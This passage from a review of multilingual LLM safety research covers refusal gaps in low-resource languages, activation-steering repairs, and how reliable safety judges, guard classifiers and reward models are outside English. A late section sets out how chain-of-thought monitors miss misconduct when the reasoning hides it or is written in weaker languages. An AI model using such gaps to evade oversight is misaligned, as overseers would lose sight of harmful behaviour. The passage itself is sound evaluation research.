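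|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Lower-resource language | 3, 5, 6, 9 | −2, 0, 2, 4 | 1 of 4 |

In the lower-resource language, the harmful request scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairings of a harmful request with a harmless one, so the AUC is 15 / 16 = 0.94. Yet the model refuses only 25% of the harmful requests. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 4.5 would raise this to 75% without making the model refuse any harmless requests.

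Weakening the harmfulness direction makes all three models refuse much less in high-resource languages, and strengthening it restores many refusals in lower-resource ones, so the direction helps cause refusal.

High separation does not prove that a model understands a request. The harmful requests in PolyRefuse come from collections such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so the two groups differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in harm. A model could give high scores to requests containing words for bombs or hacking without working out what the user wants. Harmless questions about bombs or hacking would be a harder test. Aziz and colleagues also tried harmful requests from two other collections, but paired them with the same kind of everyday instructions.

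They claim only that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures, and they accept that the separation may be too weak to use in some settings.

### Recalibrating the threshold

If the scores are only shifted, a few examples in the target language should be enough to find a better threshold. With the single harmfulness direction, one or two harmful and one or two harmless examples often improved the classification of new requests.

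Aziz and colleagues then built a repair that works while the model is running and leaves its weights unchanged:

1. Combine the harmfulness directions of the high-resource languages into a simple classifier.
2. Calibrate its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.
3. Strengthen the harmfulness direction when the classifier flags a request as harmful, and suppress it otherwise.

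They compared this with two earlier methods that also adjust activations, CAST and AdaSteer, and gave both the same data. Selectivity is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. The averages below cover the six low-resource languages and all three models.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
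| Repair, no target-language examples | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Repair, 64 target-language examples | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

CAST was no more selective than leaving the models alone, and AdaSteer made them refuse more than half of the harmless requests. It is therefore more meaningful to compare the repair with no intervention, over which it gains about 20 points.

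The target-language examples mattered most for Llama. Without them, the repair reduced Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0; with them, it raised selectivity to 41.5. In Gemma, calibration examples from a different low-resource language were often almost as useful as examples from the language being tested.

Translated MMLU questions could hardly have revealed any damage from the repair, because accuracy was only 23% to 35% before the repair and guessing gives 25%. The team still take the lack of noticeable change in accuracy as a sign that the repair does no damage.

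### When refusal does not return

After the repair, the models still failed to refuse about a third of the harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues separated the failures in which the classifier missed the harm from those in which it flagged the request but the model did not refuse.

| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Flagged, but still not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
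| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |

A better classifier or threshold could fix most of Gemma's remaining failures, but not most of Qwen's. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful requests to Qwen, yet the model refused only about a third of all harmful requests. Recalibration therefore does not fully solve the problem, even where the activations separate harmful from harmless requests. Qwen may write Amharic too poorly to produce a recognisable refusal.

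The repair also worked on IndoSafety, a test that native speakers wrote or edited rather than simply translating it from English. It covers formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, and includes local religious and political sensitivities. The repair raised refusal of harmful requests from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. The classifier missed only about 5% of these requests. But Llama failed to refuse 49.8% of the requests about local sensitivities even after the classifier had flagged them. This is good evidence of a failure to act, though without matching harmless requests, the classifier's false alarm rate is unclear.

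All three models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently. The refusal rates also depend on a single judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which labelled 66.6% of Gemma's responses to harmful Yoruba requests as refusals. Wang and colleagues measured 43.4% for Gemma on a test set of the same size, but they translated the responses into English and used a different judge. The AUC figures avoid this problem because they depend on whether the request is harmful, not on how the response is judged.

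### Literal and localised requests in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite result in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They found that almost none of the English signal for harm survives in most of the languages they tested.

The LoDNA dataset contains harmful requests in Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected literal translations from Google Translate, then rewrote each one as a localised request with the same harmful purpose but more natural wording and local references. Comparing the two versions shows whether safety fails because of the language or because of unfamiliar cultural content.

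For each language, the team calculated the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, which they call r. This is the harmfulness direction before scaling. They then measured how much of the English difference appears in the other language:

retained component = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100

If r is (3, 4) in English and (2, −1) in Hausa, for example, the retained component is (3 × 2 − 4 × 1) / 25 × 100 = 8%. A negative value means that harmful requests in the other language score *lower* on the English direction than harmless ones do, on average. These are the results at layer 16, with the literal request first and the localised one second:

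| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1%; 1.9% | −7.4%; −7.6% | −1.2%; 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6%; −2.9% | −1.6%; −3.7% | 1.0%; −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4%; −7.7% | 27.3%; 27.7% | −1.1%; −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7%; 2.4% | 5.8%; 4.9% | 8.6%; 6.6% |

The localised and literal translations differed by at most about three points, so most of the loss was already present in the literal translation. Only Llama in Swahili retained a substantial part of the English signal.

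Oppong and colleagues interpret this as a failure to act on recognised harm. For literal and localised requests, r pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, which the team take as a sign that the models encode the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. But the two versions share much of their wording, and the team compared both with the same harmless requests, so r could be similar even if the models understood neither version. A low retained component fits weak recognition equally well. The best evidence for a failure to act is an example in which Mistral gave a coherent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request, but native speakers otherwise rated its understanding of all four languages as weak.

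The team also estimated how likely the models were to begin a response with a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". The average was 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for localised ones. This measure leaves out refusals that are worded differently, so it is not a refusal rate. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that it may also be low because the models write these languages badly.

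### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Oppong and colleagues mostly measure something different from Aziz and colleagues. The retained component is the average difference in score between harmful and harmless requests, as a percentage of that difference in English. AUC is how often a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one, however small the difference. In the invented example above, the average scores are 10 points apart in English and 4.75 in the lower-resource language, so the retained component is 47.5%, but the AUC is still 0.94. Even with a retained component of 8%, the separation could be near-perfect if the scores within each group varied very little.

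The negative values are harder to reconcile. Both studies tested Llama and Qwen 2.5 models in Amharic and Swahili. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests were separated from harmless ones well above chance in every case. But Oppong and colleagues reported that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones in Amharic for Llama and in Swahili for Qwen. The two findings could hardly both be true of the same requests, direction and layer.

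The two studies used different requests, directions and layers. LoDNA extends Do-Not-Answer, whose harmful requests differ from those in PolyRefuse. Oppong and colleagues computed their direction from English alone, while Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages, which should give more weight to what the languages share. The table above gives results for layer 16 in every model, whereas Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where the direction most influenced refusal, which was layer 10 for Llama and layer 15 for Qwen. The shift that Ivanova found in Bashkir suggests that the choice of layer can matter a lot. The models also split Amharic words into many small fragments, which Oppong and colleagues think may distort the activations.

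The retained component is consistent with the refusal rates from Aziz and colleagues in Llama but not in Qwen. Llama retained 27% of the English signal in Swahili and −7% in Amharic, and refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili but 9.8% in Amharic. Qwen retained about −1% in both languages, yet refused 22.9% in Swahili and 4.4% in Amharic.

Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and recommend intervention experiments. Aziz and colleagues have already run one in two of the same languages. Their repair raised Qwen's refusal of harmful requests from 22.9% to 56.6% in Swahili and from 4.4% to 32.2% in Amharic. These gains would be hard to achieve if Qwen could not detect harm at all in those languages, but it still did not refuse about two-thirds of the harmful requests in Amharic, so weak understanding may also contribute.

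## Do automated checks on model behaviour work as well outside English?

Most refusal rates for lower-resource languages are based on judge models' labels, and studies that use different judges can report very different rates for the same model, as they did for Gemma 2 9B in Yoruba. Guard classifiers, reward models and chain-of-thought monitors could be just as unreliable in these languages.

### How a judge's errors distort a gap

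Suppose that a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in English and 40 of 100 in Yoruba, a true refusal gap of 50 points. The judge makes no mistakes in English but may make some in Yoruba:

| Invented judge's errors in Yoruba | Refusals counted | Measured gap | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 | 100% |
| Marks 18 of the 60 non-refusals as refusals | 58 | 32 | 82% |
| Misses 10 of the 40 refusals | 30 | 60 | 90% |
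| Both | 48 | 42 | 72% |

The judge that over-reports refusal underestimates the gap by more than a third. Of the three flawed judges, the one that agrees least with humans comes closest to the true gap, because its two kinds of error partly cancel out. A judge's overall agreement with humans is therefore a poor guide to how accurately it measures the gap.

Researchers can correct the refusal rate if they know, for the language, the share of non-refusals that the judge marks as refusals (f) and the share of refusals that it misses (m).

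true rate = (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

In the last row, f is 18/60 = 0.30 and m is 10/40 = 0.25, so the true rate is (0.48 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.25) = 0.40. Researchers could estimate f and m by having people label a sample of responses in each language. A single agreement figure for all languages together, such as the 92.5% for Aziz and colleagues' judge, is not enough to estimate them.

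### How often do judges agree with humans?

Studies often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as chance-corrected accuracy:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two people each labelled half of the responses as refusals at random, they would agree on 50% of the responses. If they instead agreed on 90%, kappa would be (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8.

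Several recent studies compare a safety judge's labels with human labels. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) and *IndicSafe* (2026) cover South Asian languages, Akinode and colleagues cover African languages, and *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) covers English, Chinese and text that switches between languages.

| Study | What the judge labels | Agreement with humans |
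|---|---|---|
| *IndicSafeEval* | Safe or unsafe | Kappa of 0.84 in Hindi, 0.84 in Bengali, 0.81 in Marathi |
| *Single Canonical Prompts* | Refusal | Kappa of 0.95 in English, 0.93 in Chinese, 0.85 in mixed text |
| *Single Canonical Prompts* | Unsafe compliance | Kappa of 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese, 0.81 in mixed text |
| *IndicSafe* | Safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous | Average kappa of 0.63 across languages |
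| Akinode and colleagues | Type of response | 80% in Swahili, below 60% in Yoruba and Igbo |

*Single Canonical Prompts* concludes that agreement does not degrade outside English, although every non-English figure is lower than the English one. With 55 responses each in Chinese and in mixed text, the differences could be due to chance, but a real decline could also go unnoticed.

LLM judges seem better at spotting refusals than harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that different judges agreed fairly well on refusal, at least for requests about violence, but poorly on cultural sensitivity. A refusal usually has a recognisable form, while judges may differ over what counts as harmful.

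The judge's low agreement with humans in Yoruba and Igbo casts doubt on some of Akinode and colleagues' results. They found that GPT-5.2's refusal gap averaged only 7.6 points across seven African languages, including these two. If the judge's labels differ from human labels on more than 40% of responses in a language, its errors could easily create or hide a gap of that size there.

One way to check a judge is to translate the responses into English and have it label them again. When Nawal and colleagues did this for two sets of responses, the share labelled harmful rose from 49.3% to 58.7% in one and from 48.7% to 51.3% in the other. The judge may have missed harm in the original language, or the translation may have made vague responses sound more definite. When they replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new judge labelled fewer responses harmful in every language. This matters less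 for the measured gap between languages if the drop is about as large in English.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which measures what a model loses through safety training in different languages, found more stable results. Two judge models gave nearly the same scores and ranked Korean, Thai and Chinese in the same order. But both judges, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, were OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses. Also, none of the three languages is among those with the least text.

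An automated judge's scoring rules can conceal a gap between languages even when its verdicts agree with those of humans. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 94% agreement, but it instructs the judge to count incoherent and repetitive answers as safe. Martorell and colleagues similarly counted responses that did not engage with the request as refusals.

### Does a judge give the same verdict in every language?

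Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judge models are consistent across languages, rather than whether they agree with humans. They took questions available in several languages, paired each with its correct answer, and asked five judge models whether the answer was correct. A perfect judge would accept every answer in every language. The tests covered 25 languages and used reading comprehension, school maths, translation, summary and dialogue tasks, none of which concerned safety.

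They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, treating each language as a labeller. They report an average of about 0.3, but the results in their main table average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

These values make the judges look worse than they were. Since every answer is correct, a good judge says "correct" almost every time, so its verdicts would nearly always match even if they had nothing to do with each other. The last two columns below follow from Fu and Liu's accuracy and kappa figures:

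| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading comprehension | 97.7% | 0.14 | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 54.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, school maths | 64.3% | 0.10 | 54.1% | 58.6% |

GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in any two languages 96% of the time, but its kappa was about a quarter of GPT-4o's. The maths result is more worrying because Llama rejected over a third of the correct answers, and which ones it rejected depended heavily on the language. Its kappa between English and Telugu was 0.002. Some of these rejections may have been justified, because the questions come from MGSM, where mistranslations had changed the arithmetic.

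Consistency was generally higher between English and other European languages than between English and languages such as Arabic and Telugu. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, which Cohere built for multilingual use. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades made them slightly more consistent.

Other tests have judges choose the better of two answers. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026), 10% to 14% of verdicts flipped when the answers switched between English and Chinese. *BabelJudge* (2026) showed a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, each pair of answers in both orders. In Swahili, the judge picked the same answer both times in only 48% of cases, so the order of the answers mattered more than their quality. Its overall reliability score was 0.714 in Hindi but 0.550 in Swahili, below the minimum of 0.65 that *BabelJudge* recommends for practical use.

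A model's general knowledge of a language is also a poor guide to how well it judges safety in that language. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), Cohere's Tiny Aya was the best of the models at Korean knowledge questions but the worst at judging safety in Korean.

Checks like these are still rare. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers on judge models in a large archive of language research. Only 33 used them as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most of those relied on a single judge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint testing exercise in ten languages, did have humans check its judge.

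### When a judge will not give a label

A judge is itself a model with safety training, and it may decline to label harmful material, as Dahir's judge did for 34 of 800 responses. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, found that this can happen more often outside English. They tried three judges on responses to requests in ten African languages and to the same requests in English. The table shows how often each judge failed to return a label, even after up to three further attempts:

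| Judge | Harmful requests, English | Harmful requests, African languages | Harmless requests, English | Harmless requests, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

With Gemini as the judge, a study would lose about one in 20 harmful requests in English but more than one in three in the African languages. The remaining responses might then come from milder requests in one language than in another, which would make the refusal rates hard to compare.

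Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol to label responses and had three people check its labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. One label covers both safety and language quality, and the other covers what the response does, such as refusing or giving harmful help.

| Language | Agreed on safety and quality | Agreed on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 95% | 92% |
| Swahili | 94% | 96% |
| Yoruba | 87% | 90% |

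The Yoruba figures are much higher than the agreement of below 60% that Akinode and colleagues found. A newer judge and a different method may each explain some of the difference. Azime and colleagues asked reviewers whether they agreed with the judge's label, and people tend to accept a plausible label they might not have chosen themselves. The check also leaves out seven of the ten languages, including Oromo, Twi and Wolof, which have the least text on the web.

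### Guard classifiers in ten African languages

The AfriGuard test consists of safe and unsafe requests in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Azime and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. A language model, Grok 3, wrote about 500 scenarios in English for each language, set in a country where people speak it. Native speakers checked that the scenarios were plausible.
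2. For each scenario, Grok 3 wrote two safe and two unsafe requests. One Swahili scenario concerns fake charities for refugees in Goma. A safe request asks how to register a charity there, and an unsafe one asks for a fraudulent appeal for donations.
3. Three native speakers labelled each request as safe or unsafe. All three agreed on 98.8% of the requests on average, after teams with low agreement had reviewed their labels.
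4. Google Translate translated the requests, and native speakers corrected the results.

The shared scenarios make this a harder test than PolyRefuse, whose harmful and harmless requests differ in subject. A guard cannot rely on words such as "refugees" or "donations", which could appear in both kinds of request. But the annotators agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that most unsafe requests were blatant.

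Azime and colleagues scored the guards by weighted F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe requests, weighted by the number of each. About half of the requests are unsafe, so random guessing would score roughly 50%. Nearly half of the guards scored 53.1% or less in the African languages. The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma scored 53.1%, higher than the version three times its size.

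The task was not too hard for a language model. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general model with additional training on African languages, scored 90.6%, and most of the closed models also did well. One closed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a gap of about 15 points between English and the African languages.

The guards also failed in different ways. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the others tended to flag harmless ones.

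Guards did worse still when they had to name the type of harm from a list of ten. The comparison covered five families of guard, including PolyGuard, which was built for 17 languages. Averaged over the categories, every guard scored an F1 of 33% or less in the African languages, and many scored below 10%. But the list includes categories such as "systemic risks" that are rare in the English tests on which most guards are based, and even GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 reached only 54%.

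Small models can be good guards for these languages. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned AfroXLMR, a 270-million-parameter model previously trained on African languages, to classify requests. They describe it as competitive with models up to 30 times its size, though it still performed better in English than in the African languages.

### Unsafe, or just badly written?

Azime and colleagues also had models answer the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for safety and for language quality:

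| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 79.6 | 49.0 | 74.8 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

Under the judge's instructions for these safety scores, an answer that avoids harm only because it is incoherent is no evidence of safe behaviour. *When Safety Speaks a Language* uses the opposite rule. The scores are therefore not rates of harmless answers, and Llama's 32.2 reflects its poor command of the languages as well as any harmful help it gave. Azime and colleagues report that many answers failed to help only because they were garbled, incomplete or off topic.

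They then trained smaller models on the AfriGuard data in two ways. In plain training, the model learns to go straight from a request to a suitable answer or refusal. In structured training, it first writes whether the request is safe and what kind of harm it involves. The same judge scored the results:

| Model and training | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Cultural understanding, African languages | Language quality, African languages |
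|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, before | 70.5 | 50.5 | 58.2 | 39.4 |
| Plain | 83.0 | 73.9 | 47.8 | 55.0 |
| Structured | 65.0 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| Tiny Aya Earth, before | 78.4 | 50.3 | 44.0 | 35.3 |
| Plain | 84.4 | 68.7 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| Structured | 84.5 | 66.4 | 42.6 | 46.0 |

Plain training cut the safety gap from 20.0 to 9.1 points in AfriqueQwen and from 28.1 to 15.7 in Tiny Aya. Structured training helped Tiny Aya about as much but made AfriqueQwen worse on every measure, even in English.

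Neither method improved cultural understanding, and AfriqueQwen lost about ten points on it after plain training. The test scenarios were new to the models, but they came from the same process as the training data, so gains may be smaller on requests that people write themselves.

Plain training also made Tiny Aya better at recognising unsafe requests, although it had never been trained to label them. Its weighted F1 in the African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%.

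### Two detectors, two refusal rates

A refusal detector is an alternative to a judge that needs less compute. It is a small classifier that only decides whether a response is a refusal. Azime and colleagues compared an existing multilingual detector with one they trained on AfriGuard. On the AfriGuard test data, the existing detector scored below 70% F1, while theirs scored over 90% in both English and the African languages.

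The two detectors gave different results on the same model responses. The existing one found few refusals of unsafe requests in most African languages, with Amharic and Swahili among the exceptions. The new one found more refusals across the African languages. Both found higher refusal rates in English than in the African languages, but the size of the gap depends on the detector.

The existing detector probably undercounts refusals. It was not specifically trained on African languages, and it processes at most 512 tokens (words or word fragments), so it may miss part of a long response. But the new detector could overcount refusals. It processes the request together with the response, and in its training data every unsafe request is paired with a refusal and every safe one with an answer. It could therefore have learned to recognise unsafe requests and label any response to them a refusal.

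The test data has the same pairing, so a score over 90% does not rule this out. If the detector relies on this shortcut, it would over-report refusal for any model that answers unsafe requests, especially in the languages where models refuse least. Testing the detector on mismatched pairs, such as an unsafe request with a helpful answer, would show whether it does.

### Guards have gaps within English too

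Safety classifiers can also be less accurate on dialects of English than on the standard form. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) tested 20 classifiers on 50 English dialects. Without examples or extra training, the classifiers' average accuracy was 82.8% in Standard American English and 67.1% across the dialects.

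Giving the classifiers eight solved examples reduced the gap to 1.8 points, but only because accuracy in Standard American English dropped to 67.7%. Accuracy in the other dialects also fell slightly, to about 66%. Similarly, Aya 101 had no gap on WinoGrande because it could not do the task in English.

Training on the dialects worked far better, raising accuracy to 97.4% with an overall gap of at most 0.2 percentage points. But the classifiers still missed harmful content in six dialects 5.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often than in the standard dialect. Similar overall accuracy can therefore hide a difference in the errors that matter most for safety.

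### Are reward models no better than chance?

Lucas and colleagues also make the stronger claim that reward models are only 49% to 50% accurate in low-resource languages, "regardless of model scale". They conclude that safety training after the initial training on text is "structurally ineffective" in these languages.

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same request, one of which people preferred. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss:

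loss = −log σ(score of preferred response − score of other response), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred response scores two points lower. Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, so guessing gives 50%.

The claim comes mainly from Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*. They translated an English collection of such pairs with a small translation model, NLLB-1.3B, and trained one reward model on all the languages. They trained a second version with a technique meant to strengthen reward models.

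| Version | English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French | Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Khalkha Mongolian and Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 49.4% |
| Strengthened | 65.9% | 49.9% |

The evidence comes from two versions of one reward model, based on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. With only one model size tested, it cannot show what happens "regardless of model scale". Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figure comes primarily from Shen and colleagues and needs replication in more languages.

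The reward model was also weak in the high-resource languages. Its accuracy of 63.3% is only 27% of the way from guessing (50%) to a perfect score. In the other languages, poor translation may have blurred the difference between the two responses in a pair, so that even a fluent reader could not have picked the better one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation adds noise and that they could not afford a thorough human evaluation.

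Its effect on training points the same way. Shen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on examples of good responses, then used the reward model to train it further. The table shows the share of harmful responses, leaving out irrelevant ones:

| Stage | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
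| After further training with the reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The reward model undid much of the earlier progress in both groups of languages, so it was probably poor overall. Meta's version, also trained with reward models, gave harmful responses far less often even in the low-resource languages, but only 37% of its responses in those languages were relevant to the request.

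Later safety training can still help outside English. Meta's training carried over in part, and plain training on AfriGuard raised safety scores in African languages by 18 to 23 points. Both AfriGuard models had already been trained on many languages or on African ones, which fits a weaker version of Lucas and colleagues' argument, that safety training works better when the model is proficient in the language.

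Lucas and colleagues say it would count against their explanation if a reward model trained only on high-resource languages did as well on M-RewardBench in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. M-RewardBench is a multilingual test of reward models by Gureja and colleagues (2025).

### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Accuracy at judging finished responses is only partial evidence about chain-of-thought monitoring. In their evaluations, Azime and colleagues even switched off written reasoning wherever the model allowed it. The share of misconduct that a monitor catches depends on two factors:

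share caught = share of cases visible in the reasoning × share of those that the monitor recognises

Suppose that in English the reasoning reveals 80% of misconduct and the monitor recognises 90% of what is revealed. The monitor then catches 72% of all misconduct. If the reasoning still reveals 80% in Swahili but the monitor recognises only 60% of that, it catches 48%. If the Swahili reasoning also reveals only 40% of misconduct, the monitor catches 24%. Tests of judge models provide some evidence about how well a monitor might recognise misconduct in a language, but none about how much misconduct the reasoning reveals.

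How well a monitor works depends largely on the language in which the model reasons. If the model reasons in English about a Swahili request, the monitor only has to read English, so its weakness in Swahili matters less. But the model may have misunderstood the request, and its reasoning could then look harmless because it is about something the user never asked for. If the model reasons in Swahili, the monitor faces the same difficulties as a judge, and the texts it has to read may be much longer than a typical response.

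Why a model answers a harmful request also affects whether a monitor can catch the failure. A model that recognises the harm but fails to refuse may write that the request is dangerous before answering, which a monitor could catch. A model that does not recognise the harm will probably not write such a warning. Aziz and colleagues found both kinds of failure by examining activations, but a signal in the activations may not appear in what a model writes.

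Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same harmful requests in English and in a lower-resource language, and recording the language of its reasoning. Native speakers would label the reasoning for signs of harm, and researchers could compare the monitor's results with those labels in each language.

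## Does a coreference gap predict a safety gap?

The claim that a weakness in a language "carries over" to safety can mean three things. It may mean that the languages with the largest coreference gaps also have the largest refusal gaps. Testing this requires both scores in many languages, averaged over the same models. It may mean that, within a language, the models whose pronoun accuracy drops most also show the largest drop in refusals, which requires testing many models in that language. Or it may mean that poor understanding causes both gaps. Even a strong correlation would not establish this, because a shortage of text could leave a model with a weak grasp of a language and, separately, with few examples of refusal in it. Researchers would have to improve a model's understanding and see whether it then refuses harmful requests more often.

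No work cited here tests the same models on both coreference and refusal in the same languages, so the evidence for all three claims is indirect.

### Why the published scores don't fit together

The WinoGrande scores from Alhanai and colleagues are hard to compare with the refusal rates from Aziz and colleagues. The 11 African languages with WinoGrande scores and the six lowest-tier languages with refusal rates have only Amharic in common, and the models differ. The closest match is between Llama 3 8B, which was tested on WinoGrande, and the later Llama 3.1 8B, which was tested on refusals. Llama 3 8B scored about 50% in Amharic, no better than guessing, but only 52.0% in English. Llama 3.1 8B refused 92.7% of harmful requests in English and 9.8% in Amharic. If we treat the two versions as one model, the coreference gap is about two points and the refusal gap is about 83.

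Ojastu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on WinoGrande, where it scored 55.5% in English and 54.2% in Estonian, a gap of 1.3 points. In the refusal study, its average refusal rate fell from 83.5% in the highest tier of languages to 32.5% in the lowest, a drop of 51 points. These results don't show that understanding and refusal are unrelated. The model's English score was only 5.5 points above guessing, so its coreference gap had to be small in any language. The refusal study also didn't include Estonian among its 23 languages, so there is no refusal rate to compare with the Estonian score.

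GPT-4o is a better candidate because it scores well above chance in English. Alhanai et al. and Akinode et al. both tested it in Amharic, Igbo and Xhosa, though perhaps not the same version. On WinoGrande, its margin above chance in these three languages was 28% to 47% of its margin in English. Across the seven African languages in Akinode et al., it kept about 77% of its English refusals. GPT-4o therefore seems to have kept more of its refusals than of its ability to resolve pronouns, but three shared languages are too few to show whether the two decline together. In Igbo, the judge that labelled the refusals also agreed with humans less than 60% of the time.

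### A partial match with a different test

Aziz and colleagues also ran Global-MMLU, a translated test of general knowledge, on their three models in four of the six lowest-tier languages. This comes closest to a matched comparison, although it measures knowledge instead of coreference. The table shows the unmodified models' accuracy beside their selectivity, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones.

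| | Global-MMLU accuracy | Selectivity, in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Average of the three models** | | |
| Swahili | 30.1% | 45.6 |
| Sinhala | 29.7% | 42.4 |
| Amharic | 26.5% | 20.0 |
| Yoruba | 25.4% | 17.0 |
| **Average of the four languages** | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 21.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.3% | 11.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.7% | 60.2 |

The four languages rank in the same order on both measures, as expected if the same languages are weak in both respects. This would happen by chance about one time in 24. The models do not rank in the same order, since Gemma has the lowest accuracy and by far the highest selectivity. A language's average score could therefore be a useful warning about safety in that language, even if a model's score is a poor guide to how safe that model is.

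Neither pattern deserves much weight, since all the average accuracies are within six points of the 25% expected from guessing. Gemma scored about 23% in both Amharic and Yoruba, so the test probably measured very little of Gemma's knowledge.

Aziz and colleagues' repair gives some evidence about what causes the safety gap, because it does not teach the model any new language. In these four languages, it raised average selectivity from 31 to 52 points, while no model's accuracy on Global-MMLU changed by more than 1.2 points in any language. Part of the safety gap can therefore close without the model getting better at the language, though the rest may still depend on how well the model understands it.

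### Splitting a safety gap into parts

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate the effects of the model, the request and the language. They used the 315 requests in MultiJail, each in ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four levels of output randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, producing about 1.9 million responses.

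A judge model, GPT-5.2, scored the responses. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as safe if it refused or gave only general information that nobody could act on. They left out incoherent, irrelevant and missing responses, which made up 0.7% of the total.

Their method, item response theory, comes from research on exams. A student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the student is a model configuration and the correct answer is a safe response:

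P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

As in the formula for reward models, σ turns any number into a probability. The letters i, j and L stand for the request, the model configuration and the language.

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| θ_j | Safety robustness: how reliably the model responds safely in general | 1.5 |
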